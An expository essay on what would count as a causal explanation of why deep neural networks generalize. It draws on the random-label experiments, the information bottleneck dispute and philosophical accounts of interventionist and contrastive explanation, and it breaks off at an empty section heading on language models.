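# What would count as a causal explanation of deep network generalization

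## The generalization problem and four proposed answers

A model generalizes when it performs well on cases it did not see during training. Deep neural networks, the models behind today's image recognition and language systems, generalize well on many tasks, but researchers have not settled why. The same networks can fit data that contain no pattern, so an inability to fit anything but real patterns cannot explain their success. Researchers have attributed it to the training algorithm, the flatness of the solutions that training finds, a built-in preference for simple functions, and structure in the data. These are all causal claims, and it is not obvious what evidence would establish any of them.

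### Training, error and capacity

Image classification is the usual test bed. The CIFAR-10 dataset holds 60,000 small colour photographs, each labelled with one of ten classes such as airplane, cat or ship. Researchers normally train a network on 50,000 of them, the training set, and hold back the other 10,000. A network turns an image's pixel values into a label using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. The architecture, meaning the layout of the network, determines which functions from images to labels the weights can produce. A particular setting of the weights specifies one of those functions, which is the trained model.

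Training begins with random weights and changes them so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers on the training set are from the correct labels. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer takes a random batch of training examples, calculates the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

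new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Practitioners often add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. It is one of several regularizers, additions to training meant to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set.

To say whether a model generalizes, one needs a definition of its error on cases nobody has seen yet. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, set out the standard one. It assumes that the training examples and all future cases come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs of images and labels. The true error of a model is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from that distribution. Its training error is the share of the training set that it mislabels. Nobody can calculate the true error, because nobody knows the distribution, so researchers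 estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on the held-back examples. The quantity at the centre of the theory is the difference:

generalization gap = true error − training error

Good generalization requires both a low training error and a small gap between training and test error. A model that guesses among ten classes has a gap of about zero, but it is wrong about 90% of the time on training and new images alike.

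The classical theory explains small gaps by capacity, which is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. Suppose each model in a class is a straight line on a sheet of paper, with points on one side labelled A and points on the other labelled B. There are eight ways to label three points at the corners of a triangle, and some line reproduces each one. For any four points, there are labellings that no line can reproduce. A class of curves can reproduce more of them, so it has a higher capacity.

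Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that if a class of models has finite capacity, then with high probability a large enough training set brings the training error of every model in the class close to its true error. For a training set of a given size, lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Intuitively, a class that can match only a few labellings is unlikely to match the real ones by luck, so a good match is evidence of a real pattern. The guarantee is a worst-case result because it covers every possible data distribution and every model in the class at once. The blog essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* points out that a million good models in the class do not help if a single bad one can also fit the training set.

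Practitioners concluded from this theory that, as a rule of thumb, they should keep the class of models small or penalize complexity during training, and distrust any interpolator (a model that fits its training data perfectly). Deep networks routinely break this rule. They often have far more weights than training examples and interpolate, yet still do well on new data.

### The random-label experiment

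The puzzle took its present form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to earlier work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. They contributed an experiment simple enough that every later explanation has had to account for its results.

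They trained each of several standard architectures twice on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. For the random run, they gave every training image a label picked at random from the ten classes, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled "airplane". The images, the architecture, the number of weights and the SGD settings were the same in both runs. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorize them, but they contained nothing that would help it classify a new image.

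The table gives error rates, calculated from the published accuracies, for four networks trained with regularizers switched off. Inception and AlexNet, both in reduced versions, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two are fully connected networks. All four reached zero training error on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
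|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

Guessing gives an error rate of 90%, so changing only the labels raised Inception's estimated generalization gap from about 14 percentage points to about 90. The fully connected networks also fit the true training labels perfectly, but they got about half of the new images wrong. That is far better than chance, but it is still a gap of nearly 50 points, so how well deep networks generalize depends heavily on their architecture.

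Fitting the random labels was also easy. Zhang and colleagues did not retune anything, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could still fit the training set when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. When only some labels were random, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, which means the networks learned whatever signal remained and memorized the rest. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance.

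*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) reports a recent version of the experiment in which 20 convolutional networks were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, varying only the random starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On new images they grew more confident but increasingly disagreed with one another, and across starting weights the predictions for a given image were spread evenly over the ten classes. Twenty networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either training or new images. Fitting the training set perfectly therefore does not determine a network's predictions on new images, but training on true labels produces similar predictions from different starting weights.

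### Why a small reachable set is not the answer

A defender of the classical theory could reply that SGD might reach only a small part of the enormous range of functions an architecture can express. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues call the size of this reachable part the effective capacity in their updated paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). If the effective capacity were low, the classical guarantee would apply to the reachable functions and would imply small generalization gaps on real photographs.

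The random-label result rules out this reply, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. The classical guarantee holds for every distribution, including one in which labels have nothing to do with images. When each image gets one of ten equally likely random labels, every model has a true error of 90%. If the set of functions SGD can reach had low capacity, the gap between training error and true error would have to be small, so the training error would be close to 90% too. The observed training error was zero or nearly zero. SGD can therefore reach functions that fit 50,000 arbitrary labels, and the classical theory gives no useful guarantee for a set that rich.

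The result is less surprising given how many weights the networks have. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is a little over 100,000 weights, and the networks in the table have more than ten times as many. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights, but ordinary training found them in the experiment.

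Training on real labels could still end in some small region of good functions every time. But the labels would then help determine which region, so the low capacity of a set fixed in advance would no longer explain generalization. The results also do not contradict the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, those theorems make low capacity a condition for a guarantee of good generalization, and a learner can generalize well without that guarantee.

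### What regularizers contribute

Regularization, rather than limited capacity, may explain why these networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks with and without weight decay, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as crops) and dropout (disabling a random selection of a network's units at each step). For Inception on CIFAR-10, test error was 10.95% with augmentation and weight decay and 14.25% with neither. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where test error was 22.16% with all three regularizers, 27.05% with augmentation alone and 40.20% with none. Random guessing on ImageNet would give an error of 99.9%.

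"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" concluded that explicit regularizers are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. The figures support "not necessary" in the sense that networks without any regularizer still do far better than chance. But on ImageNet, error was 18 points higher without regularizers, so an explanation of why a network reached 22% error rather than 40% would have to mention them.

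The evidence that regularization is not sufficient for generalization is that regularized networks can still memorize random labels. With dropout and weight decay on, the larger Inception network fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels and performed at chance on new images. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so whether a regularizer prevents memorization depends on the architecture.

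Some researchers think the puzzle has been overstated. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the central behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning. It fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even with some labels altered, and still predicts reasonably well. Wilson argues from this that generalization never needed rethinking, because existing theory that weighs some functions more heavily than others already covers the case. If Wilson is right, the puzzle is not peculiar to neural networks, but we still need to explain what makes a given network favour good functions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say it is still unclear how training selects a good function from so large a class.

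### Four candidate explanations

Many functions fit the training data equally well, so a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some of those functions over others. The candidate explanations differ on what makes deep networks generalize successfully.

The implicit-bias explanation is that, among all the weight settings that fit the data, the training algorithm (SGD) tends to end at ones that generalize, although nobody designed it to do so. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, SGD started from zero ends at the perfectly fitting solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

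The flatness explanation attributes generalization to training ending at flat solutions, where slight changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) divides this idea into the assumptions that flat solutions generalize better and that gradient descent favours them because they take up more of the space of possible weights.

According to the simplicity-prior explanation, a network's architecture maps randomly drawn weights to simple functions far more often than to complex ones, so a network that fits real data has probably done so with a simple function. The explanation also relies on the claim that simple functions are the ones that predict well.

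According to the data-structure explanation, deep networks generalize because real datasets have regularities. The argument is that no single method can generalize on completely arbitrary data. Simon and colleagues' examples of these regularities are the patterns that natural images share across coarse and fine scales, and the regular way word frequencies fall off in most languages.

Such explanations are also often tested on grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted that half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later induced the same delay on tasks with images, language and molecules.

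## What makes an explanation causal

Supporters of each candidate explanation hold that one factor makes a trained network's test error low. The philosopher James Woodward proposed an influential standard for judging such claims, under which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In the main rivals to this interventionist account, an explanation describes a mechanism's working parts or identifies one pattern that unifies many phenomena.

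### Why a valid derivation may not explain

An older standard, which Carl Hempel set out in 1948, counted an argument as an explanation if it validly deduced the outcome from a law of nature and the particular conditions. The usual counterexample is a flagpole. A pole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

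s = h / tan θ

When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. One can just as validly deduce the height h from the shadow's length s and the sun's elevation θ, using h = s × tan θ, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

We can tell the two cases apart by intervening. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 8 metres, but holding a board above the tip so that the shadow grows to 12 metres leaves the pole 10 metres tall.

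We can make the same mistake in learning theory. A theorem may let us deduce a low true error from some property of a trained network even when that property is only a symptom of whatever made the error low.

### Interventions and invariance

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, starts from a textbook case, the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law lets us derive the strength of the field from the charge on the wire and the distance from it. From the same derivation, we can work out how the field would change if the charge were larger, the distance greater or the wire coiled, and that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward calls these answers to what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and holds that giving a range of them is necessary and sufficient for explanation.

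Some what-if claims are misleading, though. A barometer falls before a storm, and in one sense there would have been no storm if the barometer had stayed high. But nobody can prevent a storm by moving the needle, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward therefore counts only what would happen under an intervention. A change I to the factor X is an intervention for testing whether X affects Y if it meets three conditions:

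1. I changes X, and the change in X is due entirely to I.
2. If I changes Y at all, it does so only through X. It may alter things that lie on the path from X to Y, but not other causes of Y.
3. I is not correlated with other causes of Y.

Suppose a gardener wants to know whether fertilizer makes plants taller. Dissolving the fertilizer in extra water violates the second condition, because the water may also make them taller. Giving it only to the plants in the sunniest bed violates the third.

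The conditions do not mention human beings, so a natural process can count as an intervention. They use causal terms, and Woodward accepts that they therefore cannot reduce causation to something more basic. They are still usable in practice, because the gardener has to know how the fertilizer reaches the plants and what else affects growth, but not, in advance, whether fertilizer works.

An explanation also needs a generalization that still holds when someone intervenes on the supposed cause, a property Woodward calls invariance. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it is not invariant, since putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. A generalization can hold across many systems without being invariant. For example, "flatter networks have lower test error" might hold for every network that researchers have trained in the usual way but fail when they change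 flatness deliberately.

A factor can cause test error without explaining much about generalization. If the step size is zero, a network never learns and gets about 90% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, so the step size is a cause of test error. But this fact does little to explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly also do well on new images. A useful explanation has to identify what would make such a network do worse, and by how much, over a reasonable range of architectures and datasets.

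### Why most manipulations of networks are fat-handed

Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed if it also changes other possible causes of the outcome, as the watery fertilizer does. Most ways of manipulating a neural network have this problem.

Suppose a researcher tests whether flatness lowers test error by increasing weight decay, and the resulting networks are flatter and make fewer mistakes. The increase has also reduced the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and changed the functions the networks learn. Any effect of flatness on test error has to go through the learned function, so Woodward's second condition, which allows changes along the path from cause to effect, allows the function to change. But weight decay may have changed the function in a way that has nothing to do with flatness. Changing the step size or batch size raises the same difficulty,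 because both affect training as well as the flatness of the final solution. Comparing networks that others have trained provides even weaker evidence, because a common cause may produce both flatness and low error.

In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley argues that a deep network has so many interconnected nodes that nobody can disentangle the value of one from the values of the others. Grimsley concludes that a clean intervention on a single node is likely to be impossible, and that causal explanations of deep networks therefore fail.

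This goes too far, because a researcher can set any single weight to any value and leave every other weight alone. The activity of later nodes will change as a result, but Woodward's conditions permit this because those changes lie on the path from the weight to the output. Grimsley is also mainly concerned with explaining particular decisions, such as refusing a loan. Claims about generalization usually concern average error over many images and training runs, so testing them does not require mapping how every node affects every other.

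The difficulty is more serious for quantities that summarize the whole network, like sharpness and weight norm. A researcher can change them only by changing many individual weights, and different ways of doing that can have different effects on the learned function. So the question of what would happen if a network were flatter may have no single answer until someone specifies how to make it flatter.

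### Causes that are not distinct from their effects

Interventions also require the cause and the effect to be separate things. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) extends the account to supervenience, in which one variable cannot change unless another does. The relevant test is independent fixability, which a set of variables passes if one could in principle set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. Fertilizer and water pass, but the prices on a shopping receipt and their total do not, because nobody can change the total while holding all the prices fixed. The prices determine the total by arithmetic, and it would be odd to say that they cause it.

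The learned function and the data distribution together determine a network's true error by definition, and the test error can differ from it only because of which test images happened to be drawn. Saying "the network has a low error because it learned a function that gives the right label to most images" therefore restates the low error and does not explain it causally.

This affects how we should interpret the random-label experiment. If the new images keep their true labels, the 90% error on them is an effect of training on random labels, because networks trained on true labels do much better on the same images. If the new images are also labeled at random, the 90% error follows from the definition, whatever happens in training.

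Explanations that appeal to simplicity have a milder version of the problem. The simplicity of a learned function does not determine its error, since a simple function can be wrong about almost everything. But if "simple" means "simple in the way that fits this kind of data", the explanation is nearly circular, because it assumes most of the accuracy it is meant to explain.

The candidate explanations are easier to defend as claims about what goes into training. Researchers can choose the architecture, the algorithm and the training set separately, before any learned function exists, and then measure how the error changes. A claim about flatness would likewise have to be about training, namely that steering training towards flatter regions produces different functions, which make fewer mistakes.

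### Could a theorem explain without citing a cause?

Some researchers may reply that they are not looking for causes. Training is a mathematical procedure, so perhaps a theorem about it can explain generalization directly. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) points out that philosophers also recognize structural, statistical and mathematical explanations. Woodward (1997), by contrast, assumes that all explanation is causal in a broad sense.

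A famous candidate for a mathematical explanation is Leonhard Euler's proof about the seven bridges of eighteenth-century Königsberg, which connected four areas of land. Nobody could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Euler proved that such a walk is possible only if at most two of the areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. The proof explains why every attempt failed without describing what any walker did. It can also be used to answer what-if questions. For example, removing any one bridge would leave only two areas with an odd number of bridges and make the walk possible.

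There are theorems like this about training. Take the result of Zhang and colleagues that, for linear models, SGD started from zero ends at the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Every step moves the weights by some multiple of a training input, so the final weights must have the form

w = w₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where w₀ is the starting point, the x's are the training inputs and the a's are numbers. Of all the solutions that fit the data perfectly, the one with this form is the closest to w₀. This explains why training ends where it does and tells us what would have happened from a different starting point.

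However, the theorem does not yet explain good predictions. Whether the solution with the smallest weights does well on new cases depends on how the labels relate to the inputs, so the argument needs a further premise about the data. To extend the explanation to a deep network, one would also have to show that the theorem's assumptions hold there, at least approximately. One would also have to show that the property in the theorem affects the error, because otherwise the derivation might be like deducing the pole's height from its shadow. A mathematical explanation does not require a physical intervention, but one still has to answer the what-if questions.

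### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers have already had a dispute of this kind over the information bottleneck theory, which holds that deep networks generalize because they compress their inputs, discarding details that do not help predict the label.

The theory uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the input, Y the label and T the activity of a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). I(X;T) is then the information that the layer carries about the input, and I(T;Y) is the information it carries about the label. An ideal layer would minimize

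I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

where β sets how much label information is worth relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training. They used a small network that sorted 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. Its units used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's activity fell into. Training appeared to have two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a long compression phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of SGD and held it largely responsible for the absence of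 overfitting. They argued that once the training error is small, random steps make the weights wander, which removes unneeded details of the input.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced these results and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU network also generalized well, but its hidden layers never compressed, and their information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with two other methods of estimating the information.

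They traced the difference to the shape of tanh, using a model with a single hidden unit. When the unit's incoming weight is small, its activity varies smoothly with the input, and increasing the weight spreads the activity over more bins. When the weight is very large, nearly every input pushes the activity close to −1 or 1, so almost all inputs land in the two outermost bins and the unit carries only about one bit. Weights generally grow during training, so a tanh unit first gains measured information and then loses it. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activities keep spreading out as the weight grows.

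Saxe and colleagues also found networks with every combination of compression and generalization:

| | Generalizes well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| **Compresses** | tanh network | tanh network trained on only 30% of the data |
| **Does not compress** | ReLU network; a deep linear network | Another deep linear network |

(A deep linear network has several layers but no tanh or ReLU, which makes it possible to calculate the information exactly after assuming a certain amount of noise.)

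Swapping tanh for ReLU is a fat-handed manipulation. It changes which functions the network can express and how training proceeds, and the researchers also had to use different bins. But refuting the general claim doesn't require a clean intervention. If ReLU networks generalize without compressing, compression cannot be the reason deep networks in general do. The overfitting tanh network also shows that compression does not guarantee good generalization. Compression could still help tanh networks generalize, since a cause can make a difference without being necessary or sufficient. Testing that would mean preventing compression in a tanh network without changing anything else that affects its error.

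Saxe and colleagues tested the claim about randomness more directly by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set and so has no random steps. The tanh networks compressed just as strongly, so the randomness of SGD was not needed for compression.

More fundamentally, it is unclear whether compression is a property of the network or of the way it is measured. In an ordinary network, a layer's activity is an exact function of the input and can take a continuous range of values, so the true mutual information is generally infinite. The finite values come from sorting the activity into bins, which play no part in how the network works. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins differently, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. With bins as fine as the computer's own number format, the information in most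 layers stayed at 12 bits, just enough to tell all 4,096 inputs apart.

They also showed that the measured information can change while the learned function stays the same. Consider a network with two weights that outputs w₂ × w₁ × X. Dividing w₁ by a number c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves every output unchanged, so the error is unchanged too. But if X has variance 1 and the analyst adds noise of variance σ² to the hidden unit, the measured information is proportional to

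log(1 + w₁² / (c²σ²))

and c can make this as small as one likes. Compressing a finished network in this way cannot improve its predictions. The theory could still be right about compression during training, where it might influence which function the network ends up with.

Defenders of the theory have mostly replied by measuring compression differently. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used estimators that adapt to the range of each network's activity, and found that compression does not require an activation function that flattens out as tanh does. The amount of compression varied a lot with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was positively correlated with generalization. A penalty on large weights increased compression and prevented overfitting. The theory predicts this,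 but the penalty is fat-handed, like weight decay, so the benefit may not have come from compression.

Other researchers avoided arbitrary bins by studying quantized networks, which compute with a limited set of values, so the information in them is finite and can be calculated exactly. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLU. So compression in tanh networks is not always an artifact of binning, but it depends on the activation function. Tanh is not enough in some architectures, since *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard convolutional networks that used it.

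*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulated the theory and found compression phases with five activation functions. This answers the objection that compression occurs only with functions like tanh, but not the causal objection, because a quantity that falls in every network during training could be a by-product of learning. To support the original claim, researchers would have to change the new quantity on its own and show that test error changes as a result.

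### Explanation by statistical relevance

The theory may have a more modest use. *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) connects it to the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation. For Salmon, we explain an outcome by sorting cases into groups with different probabilities of that outcome, until no further relevant factor would split a group. To explain storms, for example, we might sort days by air pressure. If the chance of a storm within each group is then the same whatever the barometer reads, we can leave the reading out.

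Räz proves that such a sorting is equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic, which is the most compact summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the question. In image classification, this summary would keep only what bears on a photograph's label. The information bottleneck generalizes the idea by allowing a summary to lose a little relevant information if that makes it much shorter. If a network's layers approach this ideal, they sort images by what is statistically relevant to the label. Räz calls this kind of explanation "general, mathematical, and subcausal".

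Because the reading is subcausal, it is compatible with the finding that compression may not cause generalization. It still depends on networks approaching the ideal, which the experiments with ReLU make doubtful. It also does not explain how training produces the sorting. Räz's 2024 chapter classifies the information bottleneck as an attempt to explain the learned function from the model and the optimization procedure. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account of that procedure relied on the randomness of SGD, but networks compress even without that randomness.

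Statistical relevance also does not distinguish learning from memorizing unless we specify which images we mean. A network that has memorized random labels sorts its training images perfectly, because every image in a group has the same label and no further detail is relevant to that label. This sorting is useless for new images. A network trained on true labels sorts its training images just as well, and its sorting mostly carries over to new ones. Räz's reading describes a good sorting but does not explain why training on real data produces one that carries over.

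## Which "why" question is being asked

The question "Why do deep networks generalize?" leaves the comparison unstated. Someone who asks why a network does better with true labels than with random ones needs a different answer from someone who asks why it does better than another network trained on the same photographs. Philosophers call the alternatives implied by a why-question its contrast class. Some disputes about generalization disappear once both sides specify which contrast class they mean.

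### Facts and foils

The philosopher Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India. A farmer might attribute it to the drought, and a World Health Organization official to the government's failure to stock enough food. Both are causes, but they answer different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, when it rained. The lack of reserves explains why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought. In both questions, the famine is called the fact, and the alternative it is contrasted with is called the foil.

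According to Lipton's difference condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. A drought that helped cause a famine in India therefore cannot explain why India had a famine when an equally dry country did not. Lipton compares this to a controlled experiment, in which two cases are alike except for one possible cause. A well-chosen foil (Q) also controls for everything the two cases share, including similarities nobody has noticed.

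van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, had already analysed why-questions in terms of contrasts. If we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, we can answer that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing it, we want to know his motives. For van Fraassen, a good answer favours the fact over its alternatives, for instance by making the fact more probable and the alternatives less so. A why-question also presupposes that the fact is true and the alternatives are false.

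### Five questions about generalization

*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* also divides the question, with separate parts on interpolation, optimization and architecture. It ends with yes-or-no answers, including "yes" on whether we know of ways gradient descent avoids the worst solutions and "no" on whether anyone has identified quantities causally related to generalization.

We can divide the "why" question more systematically by using contrasts. Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task (the loss to be reduced) and its learning rule, which includes the starting weights and settings such as step size. A researcher can keep some of these the same and vary others.

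| Why is test error low … | What stays the same | What varies | Candidates that could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| for this interpolator rather than a bad one? | Architecture and training set | The final weights, and so the learned function | Implicit bias, flatness, simplicity prior |
| with true labels rather than random ones? | Images, architecture and algorithm | How the labels relate to the images | Data structure |
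| on images rather than tables of records? | Algorithm and, as far as possible, architecture | The kind of data | Data structure, or how well it suits the architecture |
| for this architecture rather than another? | Training set and algorithm | Architecture | Simplicity prior; implicit bias or flatness if the architecture affects where training ends |
| for a larger network rather than a smaller one? | Training set, algorithm and type of architecture | Number of weights | Simplicity prior, implicit bias, flatness |

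Even these questions can need a more exact foil. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe double descent, a pattern that appears when researchers try larger and larger models on the same data. Test error falls, then rises as the models become just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, and then falls again. A very large network may do better than a tiny one simply because the tiny one cannot fit the data. But that cannot explain why it does better than a network just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, because both have zero training error.

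One proposed answer is that the larger network can express every function the smaller one can, and more, so its smoothest fit to the data is at least as smooth as the smaller network's. For this to explain the lower error, training must tend to find smooth functions, and smooth functions must suit the data.

### Why a shared factor cannot explain a contrast

In the random-label experiment, Inception classified new images well when trained on true labels but not when trained on random ones. Its architecture contributed to its success with true labels, since the fully connected networks did much worse with the same labels. But Inception had the same architecture in both runs, so architecture alone cannot explain the difference between them.

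The architecture can still be part of the answer because of how it relates to the labels. The correct label for a photograph of a cat depends on features such as ears and fur, which small filters can detect anywhere in the image. A randomly chosen label does not depend on the image. Both runs use the same filters, but the filters pick up something relevant to the label only in the run with correct labels.

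Flatness is different because it is a result of training, not part of the training setup. The same network might reach a sharper solution when trained on random labels. Flatness could then link the labels to the error, but the change of labels would still be what made the difference.

For a similar reason, data alone cannot explain why one interpolator generalizes better than another. Suppose two networks with the same architecture fit the same 50,000 photographs perfectly, but one gets 14% of new images wrong and the other 60%. They had the same data, so something else about their training must have differed, such as the algorithm, its settings or the random starting weights.

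Often, though, there is only one network, and the bad interpolator is a solution that training could have reached but didn't. Lipton admits that the difference condition does not apply neatly in such cases. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer for comparison.

Van Fraassen's idea of favouring is more useful here. The training set alone does not favour the interpolator that predicts well, because both solutions fit it perfectly, but the architecture might. If 99 of every 100 weight settings that fit the data also predicted well, picking one at random would nearly always give a good one. If only one in 100 predicted well and SGD still reliably found such a setting, SGD would be the factor favouring good prediction.

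### Which explanations compete

Explanations based on implicit bias and on data structure can both be right, though they are often presented as rivals. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, find it plausible that SGD tends to select low-norm functions, which are smooth in a certain sense. They argue that this does not explain why such functions predict well, which depends on the structure of the images. Brightness usually changes gradually across an object and abruptly at its edges, and combinations of low-norm functions approximate that pattern well.

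So SGD may explain why training ended at one low-norm interpolator rather than another kind of interpolator, while the structure of images explains why low-norm functions predict well on images. The simplicity prior is also compatible with an explanation based on data structure, because the prior could explain why a network learned a simple function but not why simple functions suit the data.

The implicit-bias and simplicity-prior explanations do compete, because both are meant to explain why training ends at a good interpolator rather than a bad one. They make different predictions about fitting the same architecture to the same data with a method that lacks SGD's bias. The resulting network should generalize about as well if the simplicity prior is responsible, and worse if SGD's bias is responsible. Both could also contribute, in which case the question is how much each contributes.

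Whether flatness is a third competing explanation depends on the claim being made about it. Flatness is part of the implicit-bias explanation if it is how SGD's bias lowers test error. But it might instead be a by-product of learning a simple function, and then it wouldn't explain the error.

### Does the choice of contrast make explanation subjective?

People choose contrasts according to their interests, so whether a theory explains generalization may depend on who is asking. Van Fraassen accepts something close to this in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the same 1980 book, where he holds that the term "explains" is "radically context-dependent". He also argues that a theory's explanatory power can be a reason to use it but does not by itself make it more likely to be true.

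He tells a story in which the flagpole example seems to be reversed. A tower casts a long shadow over a terrace. The owner says he chose the tower's height to commemorate Marie Antoinette, and that the height explains the shadow. A maid says he made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace, where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed. In her version, the shadow appears to explain the height.

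But in the maid's version, the owner's wish for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and that wish came before the tower. Context affects which causes we ask about, but it does not make an effect explain its cause.

Lipton's view allows a similar reply about contrasts. According to the summary in Lyons (2006), *Inference to the Best Explanation*, our interests determine which contrast we want explained, and the contrast determines which part of the causal story is explanatory. The farmer and the official may choose different foils, but whether it rained in other years does not depend on their interests. Likewise, researchers can choose to compare true labels with random ones, but their interests do not determine the error rates they find.

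A theorist may still pick a contrast that favours their preferred explanation and present the result as the explanation of generalization as a whole. For example, the random-label experiment shows that labels matter, but it does not show that SGD's bias is unimportant, because both runs used SGD.

### One network or a kind of network

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that what we explain can be a particular event or a repeatable pattern. The two can need different answers. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, borrows the example of a rabbit killed by a fox in a place full of foxes. That fox's whereabouts helped cause the death, but if it had not caught the rabbit, another fox probably would have. The large number of foxes explains the death better, because with far fewer of them the rabbit would probably have lived.

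The random starting weights of a network are like the individual fox. They help determine where a training run ends, but a run from different starting weights would probably have produced a similar error. For example, the 20 networks that Attri and Guth trained on the same true labels differed little in their predictions on new images. Starting weights can still explain a contrast between two networks. If two networks were trained identically except for their starting weights, and only one misclassifies a certain dog as a cat, the starting weights must have caused the difference.

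Theories of generalization are usually about kinds of network. Simon and colleagues want to accurately predict average behaviour and coarse statistics. Batterman and Woodward ask about generic features of networks, which they distinguish from asking why one particular network makes certain decisions. Evidence for such theories has to come from many training runs. The breadth of the kind also matters, because "networks that fit CIFAR-10 perfectly" includes both Inception and fully connected networks, which are much less accurate on test data.

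Explaining a regularity also takes more than naming a cause. Lipton (1991), in *Contrastive Explanations*, notes that we explain why smoking causes cancer by describing the mechanism that connects them. Similarly, experiments can establish that true labels lead to lower test error than random ones, but explaining why requires showing how training turns patterns in the labels into weights that work on new images.

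### Language models trained in a single pass

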